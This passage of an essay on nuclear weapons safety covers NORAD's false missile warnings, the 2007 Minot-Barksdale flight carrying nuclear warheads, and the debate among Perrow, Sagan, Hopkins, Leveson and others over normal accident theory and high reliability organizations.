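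The cause was a failed chip worth 46 cents. To check that its lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some zeros to twos. As with the bomber at Thule, a device for checking the warning system produced a false warning.

NORAD's decision to leave the fault in place was a risky form of trial-and-error learning, but it worked. The response had already improved somewhat by the second alert. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that on 6 June officers handled the warning without convening the higher-level conference they had held on 3 June. A declassified briefing published by the National Security Archive also reports that a backup computer became the primary one, and that the Strategic Air Command would wait for NORAD's confidence in a warning,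 or for direct sensor data, before raising its readiness.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) points out that Sagan wrote without many of these records. In them, the commands look more capable of learning, at least about particular faults, than his broader argument suggests. Staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee also visited the commands and examined both the technical cause and the organization.

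The records don't suggest that officials thought the problem was solved. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that misleading indications would occasionally recur, though according to Time he also gave an assurance that they would not lead to irretrievable action. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts.

### From Minot to Barksdale

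On 30 August 2007, a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. Nobody at either base knew that the warheads were on board. The plane was supposed to carry twelve unarmed missiles in two racks of six. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff at Minot had substituted one rack for another in the movement plan but not in the documents that crews used each day, so the crews took a rack that still had its warheads.

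Four groups were supposed to check the missiles before take-off, but they all believed the missiles were unarmed, so their errors were not independent. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons and Mistaken Shipment of Classified Missile Components*, report that the radar navigator looked at one missile on the unarmed rack and assumed the rest were the same. At Barksdale, the aircraft sat unguarded for nine hours before a crew followed its checklist and found the warheads.

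The inquiries offer little evidence of social shirking, in which someone skips a check because someone else will do it. They found that the checks had weakened over the years. The first one should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews had begun hooking up the trailer before it was finished. A sheet of paper had replaced the signs and orange cones around unarmed missiles. Some crews did not think that "verify" meant they had to look. Norman had proposed a fourth mechanism that fits better than any of Sagan's three, in which dedicated workers get around safety measures that slow them down.

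Inspectors missed all of this. Their exercises had become so limited that a unit sometimes had to prepare only one aircraft. The Board also found that the Defense Department had for at least a decade received credible warnings that attention to nuclear weapons was declining, and had done little about them. This supports Sagan's conclusion about learning but only part of his explanation, because senior officials had the warnings, which nobody had hidden, and gave priority to conventional wars.

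High reliability theorists can also find support in the inquiry. B-52 crews estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission, and their initial training included no nuclear flights. The Navy's submarines and the land-based missile force had kept a much stronger focus on that mission, and the missile force still required signatures when warheads changed hands. The lapse occurred where leadership and training had declined most, which suggests that they make a difference.

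Readers have two reasons to be cautious about this comparison. First, the Board's chairman, Larry Welch, had once led the Strategic Air Command, so he may have remembered its standards too fondly. Second, the missile force's suppliers made a mistake of their own in 2006, when a warehouse in Utah sent Taiwan four nose sections from nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. Spencer and colleagues report that Taiwan had to complain repeatedly before the US government acknowledged the error.

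A few days after the Minot flight became public, Jeffrey Lewis recommended in Arms Control Wonk's *Org Theory and the Barksdale Bombs* (2007) that the Defense Secretary call Perrow or Sagan. He predicted that ordinary personnel would get the blame, and at first he was right. According to Spencer and colleagues, the Air Force punished people up to the rank of colonel, but no generals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* reports that the general who led an Air Force review called the flight "an isolated incident".

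The response eventually went much further. Officials had expected no press interest, but service members leaked the story, and the two mistakes led to six major investigations. The Air Force's civilian head and its top general had to resign, and the service created a new command for its nuclear forces. Three and a half years after the flight, the Defense Science Board found progress but also serious remaining problems. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, notes that the board now recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units. In 2012 Spencer and colleagues found that most officers in key nuclear posts had not yet read the investigation reports.

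## How later safety researchers revised the debate

Sagan had presented two rival theories and sided with one. Some safety researchers later tried to expand that theory or combine it with the other, while others wanted to replace both.

### What Sagan added to Perrow's theory

In 1994 Perrow wrote that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". In 1999 he added an afterword to *Normal Accidents* on the major accidents of the previous fifteen years. Soon afterwards he summed up the theory in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* and credited Sagan with contributing the ideas of bounded rationality (the limits on what people can know and work out) and group interests. Perrow blamed group interests for poor training and failures to learn in the nuclear commands. He thought risky systems magnify both, which gave him another reason to call accidents in them inevitable.

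Perrow also extended the theory from accidents to catastrophes. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Hundreds of plants had posed a similar danger for decades, yet there had been only one disaster like it. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because a catastrophe also requires the right wind, people living nearby and no warning. This makes Sagan's appeal to luck less mysterious. An organization is lucky when conditions it doesn't control happen to be absent, and an analyst can list those conditions.

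Sagan returned to Perrow's book in *Learning from Normal Accidents*, which credits the book with important "seeds of theory". The article was part of a 2004 symposium that, according to Perrow's CV, also included Perrow and Weick.

### Had Sagan changed the subject?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins was much more critical of normal accident theory. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), he argued that it covers very few accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. He also argued that writers who add interests and power to the theory replace it instead of expanding it.

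Perrow had more or less conceded the first point. He said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, his term for accidents in which small failures combine in a way nobody could have foreseen. In all four, people had made large and avoidable mistakes. A theory of a rare kind of accident could still be important if those accidents were the worst ones, but Perrow's exceptions include some of the worst accidents of the 1980s.

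Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, questioned even the theory's founding case. Perrow's own account gives some grounds for doubt. In a pure system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, but three of the four failures at the plant had happened before, and the company didn't seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Perrow replied that an accident would have come eventually even if the company had tried. That may be true, but Three Mile Island isn't evidence for it, because the company was careless.

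*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, quotes a footnote from Perrow's 1999 edition about the vagueness of his definitions. He admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it had accidents. For example, someone who knows that air traffic control has few accidents may assume that it can't be very complex, then look for evidence of that. Perrow said a proper test would need stricter concepts and new cases. He later cited a study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker, which he thought had measured both properties well and supported the theory, so the definitions can be made more precise in at least one industry.

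Perrow had described the Y2K problem, in which computers might misread the new year's date, as the "quintessential" normal accident. Many systems did fail when 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credited the repairs made beforehand, and he also conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Like others before him, he was judging coupling by how things turned out.

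Hopkins's charge that interests and power had replaced complexity and coupling as the explanation for accidents applies most directly to Sagan. If interests and power cause accidents everywhere, complexity and coupling are not needed to explain them. Perrow's account of preventable accidents supports this charge. He blamed production pressure, self-serving investigations and companies that leave the public to bear the risk, all of which can operate in simple systems too.

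But interests and structure could also work together. Perrow noted that production pressure creates more of the small failures that can combine. Suppose a system has *m* pairs of parts that are dangerous if both fail on the same day, and each part independently fails on a given day with probability *p*. The expected number of these double failures per day is *mp*². If *p* is 1%, a simple system with 10 such pairs has 0.001 a day, and a complex one with 1,000 has 0.1. If managers cut corners and *p* rises to 2%, the figures become 0.004 and 0.4. The same negligence adds a hundred times as many double failures in the complex system, so structure still matters and Sagan's political account extends Perrow's theory.

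Under this extension, however, halving the failure rate would remove three quarters of the coincidences, so trying harder helps a great deal, as high reliability theorists had said. Hopkins was wrong to think that adding interests must replace the theory, but adding them does make it less fatalistic.

Hopkins also saw very little policy relevance in it. This criticism is harder to accept, because Perrow recommended abandoning some systems, shrinking others and separating parts that don't need to be together. He pointed out, for instance, that there is no engineering reason to put pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of power plants.

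### Combining the theories

By the time of the encyclopedia entry, Perrow was calling high reliability theory only "somewhat competing". Rijpma (1997) had already tried to end the deadlock between the two theories. *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability* examined how complexity and tight coupling affect the strategies that high reliability theorists favour, and how those strategies affect complexity and coupling. Perrow's theory and high reliability theory sometimes conflicted and sometimes led to similar conclusions about the same event, so Rijpma thought each could borrow from the other.

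Coupling affects whether local authority is safe. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because the sailor can only make the safe choice and the sky around a carrier is usually fairly empty. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly close to another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

Managers can also change the coupling. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake.

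This compromise is sensible, but it makes the contest Sagan set up very hard to judge. When managers make a system safer by loosening its coupling, a high reliability theorist can credit the managers, and Perrow can say that the system is no longer the kind he was worried about. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, take Perrow's side. They agree with him that air traffic control is fairly simple and loosely coupled, and say the same of aircraft carriers, so they count the good safety records of both as support for his theory. They add that La Porte and Consolini described people who knew "almost everything technical" about their work, which would rule out interactive complexity by definition. That inference is hasty, because "almost everything" leaves room for surprises, and La Porte and Consolini also wrote that these people feared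 they had missed something.

In 2003 Rijpma returned to the debate and spoke of a "dead end". Air traffic control shows one way the debate can get there, because both sides can claim the same success as support, and more successes of that kind won't settle the disagreement.

### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues wanted to restart the debate from an engineering perspective. They think both camps confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe if it makes every delivery on time while poisoning people who live nearby.

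Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief false signal, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs, the software and the engines had all worked as designed. An identical backup computer would presumably have shut down the engines too.

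In the Nautilus Institute essay, Leveson describes a case closer to Sagan's subject. During a test, a Navy pilot was told to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target. The software was designed to choose a better-placed missile in such cases, so it fired a live one. Apparently nobody involved knew it could do this.

The distinction sharpens Sagan's case against the Strategic Air Command. The command very reliably kept armed bombers in the air, and doing so was itself the hazard. When the United States ended airborne alert after the Thule crash, it removed the hazard without adding another safeguard. Leveson and colleagues consider this kind of measure the most effective and usually the cheapest. Their complaint that Perrow overlooked such alternatives to redundancy is only partly fair, since he recommended simpler and more loosely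 coupled designs.

They are also a little unfair to the Berkeley group. In his 1993 criteria for a high reliability organization, which Roberts reprints, Rochlin lists safety and performance separately and says that the organization can't easily trade one for the other. But the first criterion requires "operational reliability and/or safety", so the group did leave the distinction between reliability and safety unclear.

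A stronger objection is that the Berkeley group studied unusually favourable cases. Air traffic control had changed little in thirty years, and the aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, so a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In war, speed and military objectives may come before safety. This helps explain why Sagan found so many problems in the nuclear commands' operations of October 1962, when the commands were preparing to fight and could hardly stop for safety reasons.

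Dulac and colleagues also criticize Roberts's test of high reliability, which an organization passes if it has avoided catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions. A hazardous plant could fail at any second, so if each of the 86,400 seconds in a day counts as an occasion, a plant with one fatal accident every day could pass. They would rather compare accident rates for similar activities, and they note that the rate for landing on an aircraft carrier is fairly high.

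Their alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent, then write constraints on how the system may behave, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Each level, from regulators through managers to operators and automatic devices, enforces constraints on the level below and receives feedback about whether those constraints are working. In this view, accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not any part broke.

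The approach suits the false missile warnings well. One constraint would be that test data must never appear as a real attack on a live warning display. An analyst would ask who was responsible for enforcing this constraint in 1962 and how that person would have learned that it had been violated. Acting on the answers might have prevented the repeat in 1979.

It is less clear that Leveson's approach can replace Sagan's account of politics. Its feedback includes incident reports, and Sagan complained that people have reasons to hide incidents or rewrite accounts of them. Leveson answers that incentives, culture and law are controls too, so a good design would include them. This helps reformers see where to look, but it doesn't explain why powerful officers would accept controls that expose their own mistakes.

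Leveson also reads the nuclear record more favourably than Sagan, attributing the lack of a disaster mostly to very conservative engineering. This explanation is plausible for accidental detonations but less convincing for false warnings, because a safety device inside a bomb can't stop a president from ordering retaliation.

### Why the argument went on

Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, accepts that accidents have kept happening, as Perrow expected. He agrees with critics that Perrow's technological determinism is too narrow to explain events that are partly social, but he finds a second message in Perrow's book that may be its most valuable contribution.

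In his encyclopedia entry, Perrow argues that elites keep building systems with catastrophic potential and that other people bear much of the risk. This social argument could hold without the determinism. If it was the better part of Perrow's case, Sagan's work on interests and power belongs near the centre of the theory, and Hopkins was mistaken to treat such additions as a change of subject.

Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, calls the dispute "overexposed", meaning that it has persisted with little progress. The core arguments have hardly changed, and the schools work in largely separate communities. Haavik lists several complaints by other scholars without endorsing them. One is that people cite normal accident theory mainly to show that they know the literature. Another is that research and business have become so entangled that scholars have a commercial reason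 to advertise their differences. Roberts, a high reliability scholar herself, similarly finds it "disconcerting" that "HRO" (high reliability organization) has become a marketing label.

Haavik suspects that the familiar arguments conceal deeper disagreements about complexity, uncertainty and what counts as an event. He wants researchers to take complexity seriously, use a wider range of methods to study work, and make safety research political again. Sagan had asked for something like this last change in 1994.

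Sagan's framing has lasted better as a teaching aid than as a research programme. The 2019 post *High reliability organizations* reproduces his side-by-side comparison of the theories, but more recent writers often take up the underlying questions without using his framing. For example, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on Perrow and Leveson in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which is about artificial intelligence, to argue that reliable components don't make a safe system. They say that people usually knew of the dangers before a disaster but had social, political or economic reasons not to act, and they reject the idea that disasters are mostly unforeseeable.

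A June 2026 conference at Lund University in Sweden included "The limits of Safety circa 2025", a paper by Bram Couteaux and six co-authors (in Woltjer and Bergström, 2026, *20-Year Jubilee of the MSc Programme in Human Factors and System Safety*). Despite its title, the paper does not mention Sagan in its text or references. It is a short plan for research on three incidents in which Airbus airliners lost radio contact and their transponders, which report an aircraft's position to controllers and other aircraft. Twice, crews came too close to other traffic without knowing it was there.

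Sagan would have found the case familiar. The incidents involved a single system for managing radio and audio. French investigators concluded that its failure could compromise every barrier against a mid-air collision, which makes it a common-mode failure. Airlines were not due to finish installing the fix until the end of 2026. The investigators expected another incident before the work was finished, and regulators let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. Couteaux and colleagues report that some air traffic control organizations had still not heard of the official safety bulletin two months after it came out.
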